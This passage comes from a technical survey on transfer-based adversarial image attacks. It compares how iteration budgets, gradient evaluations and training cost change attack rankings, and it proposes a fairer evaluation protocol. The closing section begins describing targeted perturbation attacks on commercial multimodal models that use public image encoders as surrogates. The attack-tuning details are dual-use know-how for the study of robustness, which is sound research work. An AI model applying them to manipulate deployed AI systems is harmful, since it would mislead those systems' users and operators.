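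A fixed budget will sometimes be too short or too long, and the two errors are not equally harmful. In Zhao, Liu and Larson's targeted tests with the logit loss, stopping at 20 iterations would have lost most of the achievable transfer, while running past the plateau would have added only a few seconds per image. It therefore makes sense to risk running too long in targeted attacks with randomised input. In untargeted attacks on adversarially trained victims, a long run may lower the success rate, and a budget near ten iterations is safer on the present evidence.

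An attacker with several models can choose a better stopping point by holding some of them back. They optimise the image on one group of models and test it on the others, which stand in for the unknown victim. The iteration with the highest average transfer to the held-out models becomes the budget for the real attack. With four models, the attacker could optimise on three, test on the fourth, and rotate until each model has been held out once. This resembles validation in machine learning and needs no access to the victim.

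This works only if the held-out models resemble the victim. If Suya and colleagues had used ordinary networks to decide when to stop, their attack would probably have continued long after its success on the adversarially trained victim had peaked. An attacker who does not know whether the victim is adversarially trained could include both kinds of model, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each.

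The first of the 2026 papers offers some indirect evidence that the choice of stand-in matters. Liu and colleagues use a second model, the pseudo-surrogate, to guide the starting perturbation. They changed only this model in untargeted tests on segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of a street scene. Lower scores mean a stronger attack, and scores on Setr, a transformer victim, fell to 41.9 when the pseudo-surrogate was also a transformer and to between 45.4 and 45.5 when it was a convolutional network. On a convolutional victim, the best of the three pseudo-surrogates was a convolutional network. These tests used the second model to shape the perturbation, not to decide when to stop, but a stopping rule based on a stand-in would probably also work better on victims of the same kind as the stand-in.

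Holding models back usually makes attacks transfer less well, because it leaves fewer surrogates to optimise on. The attacker can choose the budget with some models held out and then optimise the final attack on all of them, but the best number of iterations may change with the set of surrogates. To avoid reintroducing selection bias, a researcher who evaluates this procedure should also choose the budget on separate images and without using the final victim models.

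A more modest remedy is to report the mean of five late checkpoints instead of the best one. On a flat curve, this removes the upward bias. The mean is the expected success of an attacker who picks one of those five iterations at random. In the example with 100 images and ρ at 0.75, averaging five checkpoints also reduces the standard error from 4 points to about 3.6. The improvement is small because averaging cannot remove the error that comes from using the same 100 images throughout.

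The average over a range of iterations understates what the final iteration achieves if the curve is still rising, and overstates it if the curve is falling. The researcher also needs to fix that range beforehand, because choosing the best-looking stretch of the curve inflates the result, though less than choosing the best point does.

An attacker could also average the images from late iterations and send the result. The averaged image would stay within the perturbation bound because each of its pixel values lies between values that already do. Averaging would preserve changes that stay constant from one iteration to the next and shrink those that keep reversing. This might remove some changes specific to the surrogate, or it might weaken the perturbation too much. The mean success rate of the separate images does not predict the success rate of the averaged image, so a researcher would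 have to test the averaged image separately.

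## Can the budget change which attack looks best?

An attack that transfers best after 20 iterations can fall behind after 100, because its transfer rate may rise quickly and level off at a low value while another attack's is still rising.

Zhao and colleagues found a clear case when they optimised images on several surrogate models together. They used three Inception-family networks and three ResNets, holding out each one in turn as the victim. This was an easy test because the surrogates always included networks similar to the victim. The table gives targeted transfer rates in percent, averaged over the six victims.

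| Loss | 20 iterations | 100 iterations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy | 51.6 | 87.7 |
| Po+Trip | 56.8 | 84.4 |
| Logit | 57.8 | 88.1 |

Po+Trip, the loss designed to keep the gradient large, beat cross-entropy by 5.2 percentage points at 20 iterations but trailed it by 3.3 at 100. The order reversed on all six victims, though a few gaps were below one point. Li and colleagues originally tested Po+Trip on this kind of ensemble with a short budget, so their setting favoured it.

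### Did Po+Trip overshoot?

Zhao and colleagues blame the growing gradient, which they think makes the steps so large that the attack overshoots good solutions. They offer this explanation mainly for a harder ensemble test, in which the surrogates differed in architecture from the victim and from one another. Po+Trip came last in some cases there, which they say is "maybe" because such a varied group of models gives a rougher loss surface. They did not measure overshooting in either test.

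The explanation is open to doubt because a larger gradient does not lengthen the step under the sign rule, and smaller steps did not help Po+Trip in the researchers' own test. Po+Trip also beat cross-entropy in long runs from ResNet50 alone, so a growing gradient is not always harmful.

Another possible explanation is that Po+Trip weights the surrogates badly. When an attack sums a separate loss for each surrogate, cross-entropy gives more weight to the models not yet fooled. A loss whose gradient grows with success would give them less. This explanation is also a conjecture, but the reversal itself was measured.

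### Fast starts and high plateaus

A simple formula shows how such a reversal arises. Suppose an attack's transfer rate after T iterations is

$$R(T) = P\,(1-e^{-T/\tau})$$

where P is the plateau and τ sets the speed, with a larger τ meaning a slower rise. Take two invented attacks. On a hard test, attack A has a plateau of 50% and a τ of 20, and attack B has a plateau of 80% and a τ of 100. On an easy test, both are faster and both plateaus are close to the ceiling: 98% with a τ of 5 for A, and 99% with a τ of 25 for B.

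| Test | Attack | 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard | A | 31.6 | 49.7 | 50.0 |
| Hard | B | 14.5 | 50.6 | 76.0 |
| Easy | A | 96.2 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Easy | B | 54.5 | 97.2 | 99.0 |

On the hard test, A scores more than twice as high as B at 20 iterations. The curves cross just before iteration 100, and by 300 B is 26 points ahead. Curves of this shape cross exactly once whenever the attack with the steeper start has the lower plateau, so that attack looks better on a short budget but falls behind on a long one.

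On the easy test, the attacks perform almost equally well from iteration 100 onwards. A researcher who looked only at those results would miss both A's speed and B's greater strength on hard victims.

The real ensemble test behaved in much the same way. With single surrogates, the logit loss's lead over cross-entropy usually widened in longer runs, but on the easy ensemble it shrank from 6.2 points at 20 iterations to 0.4 at 100. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports results for a harder ensemble, in which the attacker optimises on three of the four usual architectures and tests on the fourth. After 300 iterations, cross-entropy averaged 38.5% and the logit loss 65.9%, a gap of 27.4 points that did not show up on the easy ensemble.

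### An attack that starts late

The most detailed evidence comes from Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, who measured targeted transfer at five budgets up to 400 iterations. Their method, RAP, looks for an adversarial image whose neighbours also fool the surrogate. The reasoning is that another network's loss resembles a slightly altered version of the surrogate's, so a solution in a narrow dip may not survive the change, whereas one in a broad flat region should. Leaving out random transformations, the objective is

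$$\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lVert n\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_n} J(x'+n,\,t)$$

where J is the attack loss, x′ the adversarial image and n an extra perturbation that works against the attack. At each iteration, RAP starts with n at zero and takes eight steps of 2 that raise the loss. It then computes the gradient at the disturbed image x′ + n and uses it to update x′. In the targeted tests, n could reach 16, as much as the attack's own perturbation bound.

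RAP slows the attack down at first. Qin and colleagues suggest that images from the early iterations barely fool even the surrogate, so there is little point in making them robust. Their late-start version therefore runs the ordinary attack until iteration 100 and then switches RAP on.

The table gives targeted transfer rates, in percent, for attacks crafted on ResNet-50 with the logit loss, a perturbation bound of 16 and a step size of 2. Admix is an input transformation that blends a little of other images into the attacked image.

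| Victim model | Attack | 10 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inception-v3 | Admix | 1.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Inception-v3 | Admix + RAP | 0.6 | 14.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| Inception-v3 | Admix + late-start RAP | 1.4 | 5.7 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 19.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | DI | 8.4 | 54.8 | 60.4 | 61.2 | 62.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | DI + RAP | 0.1 | 40.6 | 53.2 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
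| DenseNet-121 | DI + late-start RAP | 8.4 | 54.6 | 70.9 | 72.5 | 73.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | MI, TI, DI and Admix | 48.0 | 88.7 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 91.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | The same + RAP | 20.3 | 83.2 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 89.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | The same + late-start RAP | 47.9 | 88.5 | 93.5 | 93.8 | 93.6 |

With Admix and Inception-v3, the ranking of the three versions depends on the budget. At 10 iterations, plain Admix and the late-start version tie for first. At 100, ordinary RAP is far ahead of both. From 200 onwards the late-start version leads, and at 400 its success rate is more than three times that of plain Admix.

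A study limited to 100 iterations would have found no benefit from the late start, because the late-start attack is identical to Admix up to that point. The late start would even have looked worse than ordinary RAP, which had already reached 14.6%. Qin and colleagues tried starting points from 0 to 200 in long runs and found that the benefit generally grew up to about 100 and then flattened. Testing the late start at 100 iterations would be unfair, because anyone restricted to that budget would presumably switch RAP on earlier. A short budget can distort a ranking when an attack's settings suit a longer run.

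With DI and DenseNet-121, ordinary RAP trails by 14.2 points at 100 iterations and by 1.8 at 300, then leads by 2.3 at 400. The last two gaps are small, so the exact point where RAP takes the lead is uncertain. The usual budget for targeted attacks is now 300 iterations, which Wang and colleagues use, among others, and in this comparison the order changes just after that point.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends doubling the number of iterations and checking that the success rate does not rise. A ranking of two attacks is only safe if neither success rate rises. Between 200 and 400 iterations, DI gained 2.2 points and DI with RAP gained 11.7, so their order at 200 could still change. The check is less reliable for an attack that changes partway through. If Admix had levelled off by iteration 50, doubling the budget from 50 to 100 would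 have shown no rise for the late-start version, even though its success rate tripled after 100.

These comparisons give each attack the same number of iterations, but not the same amount of computation. RAP needs much more computation because it takes eight extra steps per iteration. Suya and colleagues found that two attacks that performed similarly at equal iterations differed much more at equal running time.

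### Other crossings

Wei and colleagues' own attack, self-universality (SU), shows a similar reversal. At each iteration, SU crops a random patch covering a tenth of the image, enlarges it to full size and adds the same perturbation to both the patch and the whole image. It optimizes the perturbation so that the surrogate classifies both as the target class and produces similar internal features for them. The table shows transfer rates from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, in percent, averaged over three runs. All four attacks used MI, TI and DI.

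| Attack | 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy | 27.1 | 39.7 | 44.3 |
| Cross-entropy + SU | 6.2 | 27.8 | 54.2 |
| Logit | 30.4 | 64.4 | 71.8 |
| Logit + SU | 23.8 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Adding SU to an attack that uses cross-entropy loss cuts the transfer rate by more than three quarters at 20 iterations and by 11.9 points at 100, but raises it by 9.9 points at 300. Wei and colleagues say that SU needs more iterations to converge.

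RAP and SU both try to prevent overfitting by making the attacker's task on the surrogate harder, which probably explains why they start slowly. Short budgets therefore put methods designed to improve transfer at a disadvantage. Similarly, Huang dropped random augmentation in the 2017 competition because it hurt targeted success in short runs.

In Qin and colleagues' results, the ranking of two older methods, Admix and DI, also reverses, independently of RAP. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, Admix led DI by 23.6% to 8.4% at 10 iterations. They were almost level at 100, by which point Admix had stopped improving, and at 400 DI led by 62.6% to 54.6%. The ranking of loss functions can change too. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the C&W loss started slowly but apparently overtook cross-entropy.

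In untargeted attacks, more iterations can weaken the methods that do best early on. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect, reports that several momentum-based attacks did best at 10 iterations and then got worse, while most other methods needed about 50 to reach their best. A comparison at 10 iterations therefore favors those momentum attacks. Step size partly explains the decline, because after it was adjusted, three momentum attacks did at least as well at 50 iterations as at 10.

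### Where the order held

Many rankings do not depend on the budget. In Zhao and colleagues' single-surrogate tests, the logit loss beat cross-entropy at 20, 100 and 300 iterations on all nine pairs whose surrogate was ResNet50, DenseNet121 or VGG16, although a short run would have understated its advantage.

With VGG16 as the surrogate, adding SU to the logit loss helped at every budget and on every victim, although the gains at 20 iterations were at most 0.4 points. DI overtook Admix on DenseNet-121, but Admix stayed ahead at every budget on Inception-v3, with 5.8% against 1.5% for DI at 400 iterations. Whether one attack overtakes another can therefore depend on the victim.

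In one of the cases tabulated above, adding ordinary RAP to a baseline of MI, TI, DI and Admix lowered transfer to DenseNet-121 at every budget, although the gap shrank from 27.7 points to 2.0 as the budget grew. The baseline was already above 90%, which left little room for improvement. On Inception-v3, where the same baseline reached only 50.8%, RAP raised the rate to 57.1%.

### Reversals at a fixed budget

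The surrogate, the victim, the images and the perturbation bound stayed the same while the number of iterations changed, so the budget explains the reversals above. Other choices can also reorder attacks at a fixed budget.

The choice of target class is one of them. Zhao and colleagues ran attacks with the three losses for 300 iterations and varied the target's rank in the model's prediction for the original image. Rank 2 is the model's second most likely class, and rank 1,000 is its least likely. The table gives targeted transfer rates in percent.

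| Rank of the target class | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 89.9 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| 10 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| 200 | 49.7 | 58.4 | 75.0 |
| 500 | 43.1 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| 800 | 37.0 | 49.1 | 65.1 |
| 1,000 | 25.1 | 38.2 | 52.8 |

Cross-entropy is the best loss when the target is the second-ranked class and the worst at every other rank tested. When the target is the lowest-ranked class, the logit loss succeeds more than twice as often as cross-entropy. This may be because the main obstacle to a second-ranked target is the original class, which cross-entropy pushes down and the logit loss does not include. A researcher who tested only these easy targets would choose the wrong loss for most others, however many iterations the attacks ran.

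Which attack looks best also depends on the surrogate. After 300 iterations, Po+Trip scored 12.1 points higher than cross-entropy when transferring from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, but 4.7 points lower when transferring from DenseNet121 to ResNet50.

Architectural similarity affects how well a test separates attacks, as the easy and hard ensembles showed, but similarity is hard to judge from a model's type. *BlackboxBench* tested untargeted transfer among 12 networks from four families, two convolutional and two transformer. Attacks usually transferred reasonably well within a family, but transfer between families did not follow the split between convolutional networks and transformers. Attacks transferred well in both directions between ConvNeXt, a convolutional family, and Swin, a transformer family.

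The best method can differ even between two transformer victims. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) compares ways of fine-tuning a finished adversarial image, including ILA and FFT. Starting from images made on ResNet50 with the logit loss, ILA scored 20.3% on Swin and FFT scored 18.9%, but on ViT-B/16 FFT scored 5.3% and ILA scored 3.8%. These gaps are small and could partly be noise.

The perturbation bound can also change how attacks rank, as it did when Zhao and colleagues compared the logit attack with trained generators. *BlackboxBench* found the same sensitivity in four untargeted attacks that try to change meaningful features of the image. These attacks far outperformed the others when the bound was large, but their performance dropped more than the others' when it was small.

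## What should be held equal when attacks are compared?

Two attacks that each run for 300 iterations can differ tenfold in computation, because one iteration may contain many gradient evaluations. Researchers usually equalise iterations anyway. They could instead equalise gradient evaluations, running time, or total computation, including training.

| Unit | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
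| Iterations | Updates to the image | Ignores the work done for each update |
| Gradient evaluations | Forward and backward passes through surrogate models | Ignores model size and any other processing |
| Running time | Everything the computer does to make the image | Changes with the hardware and the code |
| Total cost | The attack plus any training beforehand | Depends on how many images share the training |

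### Converting iterations into gradient evaluations

If every iteration does the same work, the number of gradient evaluations per image is

$$G = T \times c \times m$$

where T is the number of iterations, c the number of copies of the image processed in each iteration, and m the number of surrogate models. With one surrogate model, 20 iterations cost 20 gradient evaluations with one copy and 100 with five. Ten iterations with 30 samples each cost 300, as much as a 300-iteration run with one copy.

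Some attacks from earlier sections look much more expensive after this conversion:

| Attack | Iterations | Gradient evaluations per iteration | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logit attack with MI, TI and DI | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Block-wise attack | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| RAP, late start | 400 | 1, then 9 | 2,800 |
| RAP from the beginning | 400 | 9 | 3,600 |

RAP adds eight steps to each iteration, so an iteration takes nine gradient evaluations instead of one. In the targeted tests from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, plain DI reached a success rate of 62.6% after 400 evaluations. DI with RAP from the beginning reached only 40.6% after 900 evaluations (100 iterations), and it was ahead of plain DI only at iteration 400, after 3,600 evaluations.

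The late-start version's lead over plain DI is more secure and would probably remain at equal computation. It had reached 70.9% by iteration 200, after 1,000 evaluations. Plain DI gained only 2.2 points between 200 and 400 evaluations, and would have needed another 8.3 between 400 and 1,000 to match it.

The conversion also changes which baseline result is relevant. Suppose a new targeted attack averages 15 copies per iteration over 20 iterations, for a total of 300 gradient evaluations, and is tested from ResNet50 to DenseNet121. At equal iterations, the baseline is the 29.3% that the logit attack reached after 20 iterations, but at equal gradient evaluations it is the 72.5% that the same attack reached after 300.

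An attacker with 300 gradient evaluations can use them for more iterations or for more copies of the image at each iteration. More copies give a better estimate of the average gradient, but fewer iterations leave fewer chances to correct the perturbation. At the usual bound and a step of 2, a ten-iteration run leaves only two steps for corrections. The best split probably differs between attacks, so a fair comparison should fix the total number of evaluations and use the best split for each attack.

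### Equal numbers of input copies

In their 2022 evaluation of untargeted attacks, Zhao and colleagues criticized two practices. Researchers often tested a new attack only as an addition to an old one. The Admix paper, for example, compared Admix plus SI with SI alone. When researchers compared attacks directly, the newer ones often used more copies of the image. SI (which scales the pixel values), VT (which adds random noise) and Admix all use several copies by default, while DI and TI use one.

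All five attacks in the evaluation used the same number of copies. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and five copies each, DI, the oldest attack, always did best and TI often came second, while Admix transferred poorly. Every attack improved with more copies, but DI and TI stayed ahead at 1, 5 and 20.

The later tests from ResNet-50 used five copies and 50 iterations, or 250 gradient evaluations. These are the untargeted success rates in percent:

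| Victim model | DI | TI | SI | VT | Admix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inception-v3 | 69.8 | 63.0 | 61.8 | 67.1 | 53.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.0 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 95.4 | 86.7 |
| VGG-19 | 99.1 | 96.1 | 85.6 | 92.5 | 83.5 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's success to the diversity of its transformed images, which they measured by the effect on the model's highest logit. DI scored 0.23, more than 100 times as much as TI in second place. SI came third and VT fourth, both close to zero, while Admix scored −0.035. The order roughly matches the attacks' performance, but only because Admix's negative score puts it last, when by absolute value it would come second. The measure seems to mix diversity with whether the transformation leaves the original class recognisable.

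The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues puts Admix and DI in the opposite order. In untargeted attacks from ResNet-50, Admix reached 67.7% on Inception-v3 and DI 57.1%. The number of copies is the most obvious explanation, but this benchmark also used momentum and only ten iterations, so the reversal may have several causes.

Attacks within one group can use the same number of copies while the evaluation as a whole still gives some attacks more computation than others. In the 2022 results, the momentum attacks ran for ten iterations with one copy, a twenty-fifth of the computation DI received. That was reasonable for testing what each attack can achieve, because momentum attacks gained nothing from longer runs. But it provides little evidence about which attack makes better use of the same computation.

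### Equal gradient evaluations

Liu and Wang (2025) matched gradient evaluations directly in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*. Their method, LI-Boost, shifts the perturbation, but not the image, by up to six pixels in each direction. At each iteration it averages the gradients for 30 such shifts, so that the finished perturbation still works when slightly displaced. Ten iterations therefore take 300 gradient evaluations, compared with ten for the ordinary momentum attack.

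To check whether the extra computation explained LI-Boost's improvement, Liu and Wang ran the momentum attack for 300 iterations. The attacks were untargeted, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate model. On Inception-v3, the momentum attack's success rate was 34.5% after ten iterations and 30.4% after 300, while LI-Boost reached 45.3%. On the other unseen models, the longer run raised the success rate only a little or slightly lowered it. They conclude that the gain comes from the shifted perturbations, not the additional gradients.

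The control rules out the explanation that any attack would have improved with 300 gradient evaluations. It is a weak test of whether LI-Boost uses those evaluations well, because momentum without random preprocessing was already known to gain almost nothing from long runs. The step size may also have put the long run at a disadvantage. The paper sets the step to the bound divided by the number of iterations, so if the control followed this rule, its step shrank from 1.6 to about 0.05.

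In the same paper, a stronger competitor, DI with momentum, beat LI-Boost with momentum on all eight unseen models with ordinary training. On Inception-v3, the rates were 52.4% and 45.3%, respectively. With its usual single copy, DI needs ten gradient evaluations, one thirtieth of LI-Boost's total.

Adding LI-Boost to DI raised the rate on Inception-v3 to 61.0%. But this again multiplies the gradient evaluations by 30, and the equal-computation control covers only the momentum attack. A more informative control would give DI 30 randomly resized copies per iteration. The results with equal copies suggest that DI would improve, but they don't show whether it would reach 61%.

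The choice of control matters even more for targeted attacks. The momentum attack would be too easy to beat because it hardly transfers at any budget. The logit attack with DI improves greatly over 300 iterations, so a targeted method that uses several gradient evaluations per iteration should have to beat it at the same total number of gradient evaluations.

### Equal running time

Suya and colleagues argue that an attacker cares about success within the time available and has no reason to care about the number of iterations. They ran 11 targeted attacks with DenseNet201 as the victim, first for 100 iterations each and then for 30 minutes per batch.

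With the same number of iterations, SMI-FGSM, which combines gradients from different regions of the image, did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with DI. With the same running time, MIDI-FGSM did better. It was nearly twice as fast, so it completed about twice as many iterations.

The gap at equal iterations was small, and MIDI-FGSM's success rate fluctuated by about ten points late in the run, so this reversal is not very reliable. The comparison with Admix is more convincing. MIDI-FGSM and Admix seemed close at equal iterations but were much further apart at equal time. MIDI-FGSM reached a success rate of nearly 80% in less time than Admix needed for 40 iterations.

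Running time includes work that a count of gradient evaluations leaves out. Among the attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ODI renders the image onto a random three-dimensional object with varying lighting and viewpoint, and STM mixes the image with versions of itself from a style-transfer network. These steps could make either attack slower than a simpler one that uses the same number of gradient evaluations.

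Running time, however, depends on the hardware. Suya and colleagues acknowledge this but chose time because the relative speeds of an attack's components also vary with hardware, which makes it hard to convert the components' work into one standard count.

In Liu and Wang's timings on one RTX 4090 graphics card, adding LI-Boost to the momentum attack raised the time per image from 0.37 to 2.97 seconds, an eightfold increase for 30 times as many gradient evaluations. For BSR, an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, the time rose from 0.79 to 15.21 seconds, about nineteenfold. Time rose more slowly than the number of evaluations, probably because graphics cards can process several copies of an image in parallel.

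Another table in the same paper gives 0.07 seconds for what appears to be the same momentum attack and 1.92 seconds with 25 shifts per iteration, about a 27-fold increase, which is nearly in line with the computation. The main experiments ran on a server with H20 cards, which may account for some of the difference between the tables. Dividing the slower LI-Boost time by the faster baseline time would make the method look 42 times slower instead of eight. Times in seconds are therefore comparable only when one researcher measures every attack on the same machine, with the same batch size and equally efficient code.

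### Adding the cost of training

Once trained, a generator needs almost no computation per image, but TTP, the method of Naseer and colleagues, requires training a separate generator for each target class. The logit attack needs no such training but optimises every image from scratch.

The 2021 comparison by Zhao, Liu and Larson did not account for this difference. TTP did somewhat better at a bound of 16 but not at 8. Whether the advantage at 16 justifies training TTP depends on how many images the attacker wants to alter.

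If training costs F and each image then costs a, the average cost over n images is

$$C(n) = \frac{F}{n} + a$$

Each TTP generator trained for 20 passes through 50,000 photographs, or a million image presentations. For each presentation, the gradient passes back through the surrogate model to reach the generator, so F is at least a million gradient evaluations, not counting the generator's own computation. The computation needed to use the trained generator, a, is close to zero.

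| Images altered for each target class | TTP, evaluations per image | Logit attack, evaluations per image |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 3,333 | 300 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 300 |

By this rough count, TTP takes fewer gradient evaluations than the logit attack only after about 3,300 images per target class. An attacker who wants many images labelled as one class may reach that number. But an attacker who wants one image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have to train 1,000 generators, which would take at least a billion gradient evaluations, compared with 300,000 for the logit attack.

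The comparison could also equalise total computation. With 1,000 images for one target class, training TTP takes as much computation as 1,000 gradient evaluations per image, so the logit attack should also run for 1,000 evaluations instead of stopping at 300. The extra evaluations might not improve it much, but that would need to be measured.

Attackers can also spread the computation for training a generator over several perturbation bounds. Zhao and colleagues explain that the generator's output is clipped to the permitted range, so the same generator can be used for different bounds, whereas per-image optimisation has to start again for each one. The training bound still matters, however. For GAP, an early untargeted generator, training bounds between 8 and 16 worked best, even when the attack used a different bound.

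The Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) requires compute both to train its classifiers and to optimise each image separately. Covering all 1,000 classes at the 14 layers tested in DenseNet-121 would take 14,000 classifiers. If the attacker trains classifiers at many layers to find the best layer, the compute used in that search belongs in F too, even though the finished attack uses a single layer.

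The original FDA paper and the 2021 test on unbounded noise images both equalised the number of updates but not the training. In the 2021 test, the simple attacks beat an extended version of FDA, and counting the training as well would have increased their advantage.

Some attacks train the surrogate model before optimising any image, and the iteration count does not include that training. In the untargeted benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate beforehand, had the highest average among attacks that modify the surrogate, at 86.4%. BPA, which changes only how gradients pass through the network, averaged 66.5%. Both optimised the image for ten iterations. An attacker can reuse the fine-tuned network for every image and every target class, so the fine-tuning is easier to spread over many attacks than the training of a generator for one class.

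Training also requires data, whereas the logit attack uses only the image it alters. Suya and colleagues show that, among attacks that may query the victim, a new method called ODS-RGF had seemed better than the Square Attack mainly because it used surrogate models. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for the Square Attack, which had no surrogates. When they gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates, trying transfer first and querying only when it failed, its average fell to 117.

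### Would a real attacker run out of iterations?

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. A threat model, which states what an attacker knows and may do, can reasonably limit how much the attacker changes the image. It should not restrict the attacker's method, so an evaluation should include a strong attack with many iterations.

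The argument is persuasive for a single image. Zhao, Liu and Larson reported that 300 iterations took about three seconds. At that speed, 100 iterations take about one second and 1,000 take about ten, and almost any attacker can wait the extra nine seconds.

The guide is for defenders testing their own models, where the attacker can see the victim's gradients. Stopping an attack too early in that setting makes the defence look stronger than it is. In a transfer attack, further iterations improve the result on the surrogate but may not help on the victim, so having enough compute for 1,000 iterations is not always a reason to run them. The guide's argument is therefore a better reason to test long runs than to report only the longest one.

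The guide's doubling test also needs a fixed step size α. According to the guide, an attack generally needs more iterations when the bound ε is larger and fewer when the step is larger, so the number needed is roughly proportional to ε/α. If the researcher sets α to ε/T, where T is the iteration budget, that ratio equals T. Doubling the budget then also doubles the number of iterations needed, so the researcher cannot tell from the test whether the original run was long enough.

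Even so, one reason to limit computation is that a standard limit makes results easier to check, because a group with little equipment could not repeat many long experiments. Suya and colleagues gave each of their 11 attacks 30 minutes per batch of images, a total of five and a half hours per batch. Based on Liu and Wang's timings, running BSR with LI-Boost on their 5,000 test images would take about 21 hours on one graphics card, compared with just over an hour for BSR alone.

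Attackers may also want to alter many images. At three seconds each, a million images take about 35 days on one card with 300 iterations, but a little over two days with 20. A spammer with a large collection, or someone who must alter each image and send it immediately, might sensibly accept a lower transfer rate. Suya and colleagues cite research finding that real attackers prefer cheap methods they can automate. The attacker's labour matters too, and an attack that needs a new model or careful tuning for every target class requires more of it.

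These are reasons to compare attacks at several compute budgets, including small ones, but not to present the result at a small budget as the limit of what targeted attacks can achieve.

### What the 2026 benchmark fixes

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues fixes the perturbation bound at 16, the step at 1.6 and the number of iterations at 10 for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. The 300 iterations correct the old practice of stopping targeted attacks after 10 or 20. Most attacks use ResNet-50 as the surrogate and momentum as the underlying method, and are compared only with others in their category. But these common settings do not equalise the number of gradient evaluations, running time or training.

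The omission affects the benchmark's own argument about fairness. Wang and colleagues note that several newer gradient-based attacks failed to beat VMI, the momentum version of VT, and take this as a sign that earlier papers made unfair comparisons. For example, VMI averaged 52.7% and AI-FGTM 36.3%. By their description, however, AI-FGTM computes one gradient per iteration, while VMI also averages gradients at points around the image, so the comparison gives VMI more computation. AI-FGTM may still deserve its low rank.

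Running every attack for the same number of iterations can also leave some with unsuitable settings. IDAA, a targeted attack that adapts its step size to different regions of the image, made the surrogate itself predict the target class for only 34.3% of images after 300 iterations. Most other input-transformation attacks in the targeted tests reached nearly 100%. IDAA may be weak, or it may need a different step size or more iterations, so its transfer rate in this benchmark is poor evidence of what it can achieve.

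### A protocol for two different questions

Researchers can ask which attack transfers best when computation is plentiful, or which transfers best for a given amount of computation. They can't reliably answer either question from one table with a single iteration count.

Each attack should have its own budget if the aim is to find the highest plateau. The researcher fixes the step size and doubles the number of gradient evaluations until the transfer rate stops rising, making these choices on images and victim models kept separate from the final test. The researcher then uses the chosen budget in the final test, whatever the curve looks like, rather than picking the best iteration afterwards. If an attack is still improving at the largest budget the researcher can run, the paper should report its result as a lower limit.

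Deciding whether a rate has stopped rising requires an allowance for noise. Because both runs use the same images, only those whose outcome changes matter. If b images succeed only in the longer run and c only in the shorter one, the standard error of the difference between the rates is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that, among 1,000 images, doubling the budget gains 60 successes and loses 40. The success rate rises by 2.0 points with a standard error of about 1.0, so the attack may still be improving. If it instead gained 52 and lost 48, the rate would rise by only 0.4 points, well within the noise. The same calculation works for two different attacks tested on the same images.

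To compare efficiency, the researcher should run every attack at the same set of budgets, for example 20, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 gradient evaluations per image. The researcher may divide each budget between iterations and copies differently for each attack, and should choose settings such as RAP's starting point to suit the budget. The researcher should also time all the attacks on one machine, because attacks that use the same number of gradient evaluations can take different amounts of time.

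Efficiency should be reported as the transfer rate at each amount of computation, or as the computation needed to reach a chosen rate such as 50%. Dividing the rate by the computation is less useful. From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, the logit attack achieved 1.5 percentage points per gradient evaluation at 20 iterations and 0.24 at 300, so the ratio would favour the 20-iteration run, which failed on most images.

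For either question, the attacks should use the same images, target classes, perturbation bound and surrogate models, and have access to the same additional data. The baseline should also receive any general improvement that the new method uses, such as the logit loss or a better form of random resizing. Otherwise the measured gain includes the effect of those improvements as well as that of the new idea.

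A paper that follows this protocol should report:

- the iterations, copies per iteration and number of surrogate models, with the resulting gradient evaluations per image
- the step size, and whether it changes with the budget
- the transfer curve for each victim model, and the number of test images
- the time per image for every attack, with the graphics card and batch size
- the data and computation used for training, how many target classes the trained model covers, and how many images would repay the cost
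- how the researchers chose the settings for the new attack and for the baselines, and which images and victim models they used to choose them
- the result of a simple attack with the logit loss and random resizing, given the same number of gradient evaluations as the new method

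## Do the same effects appear in attacks on commercial multimodal models?

Stopping early also makes targeted attacks look weaker on commercial multimodal models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which take an image and answer in text. Two teams varied the iteration budget in 2026, and both found large gains up to 300 iterations and little change after that. Neither varied the budget of a rival attack, so their results don't show whether the budget also changes how attacks rank.

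A multimodal model has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker picks a target image and alters another photograph to make the victim describe it as if it were the target. The surrogates are public image encoders, networks that turn an image into a set of numbers called features. The attack brings the altered photograph's features closer to the target's.

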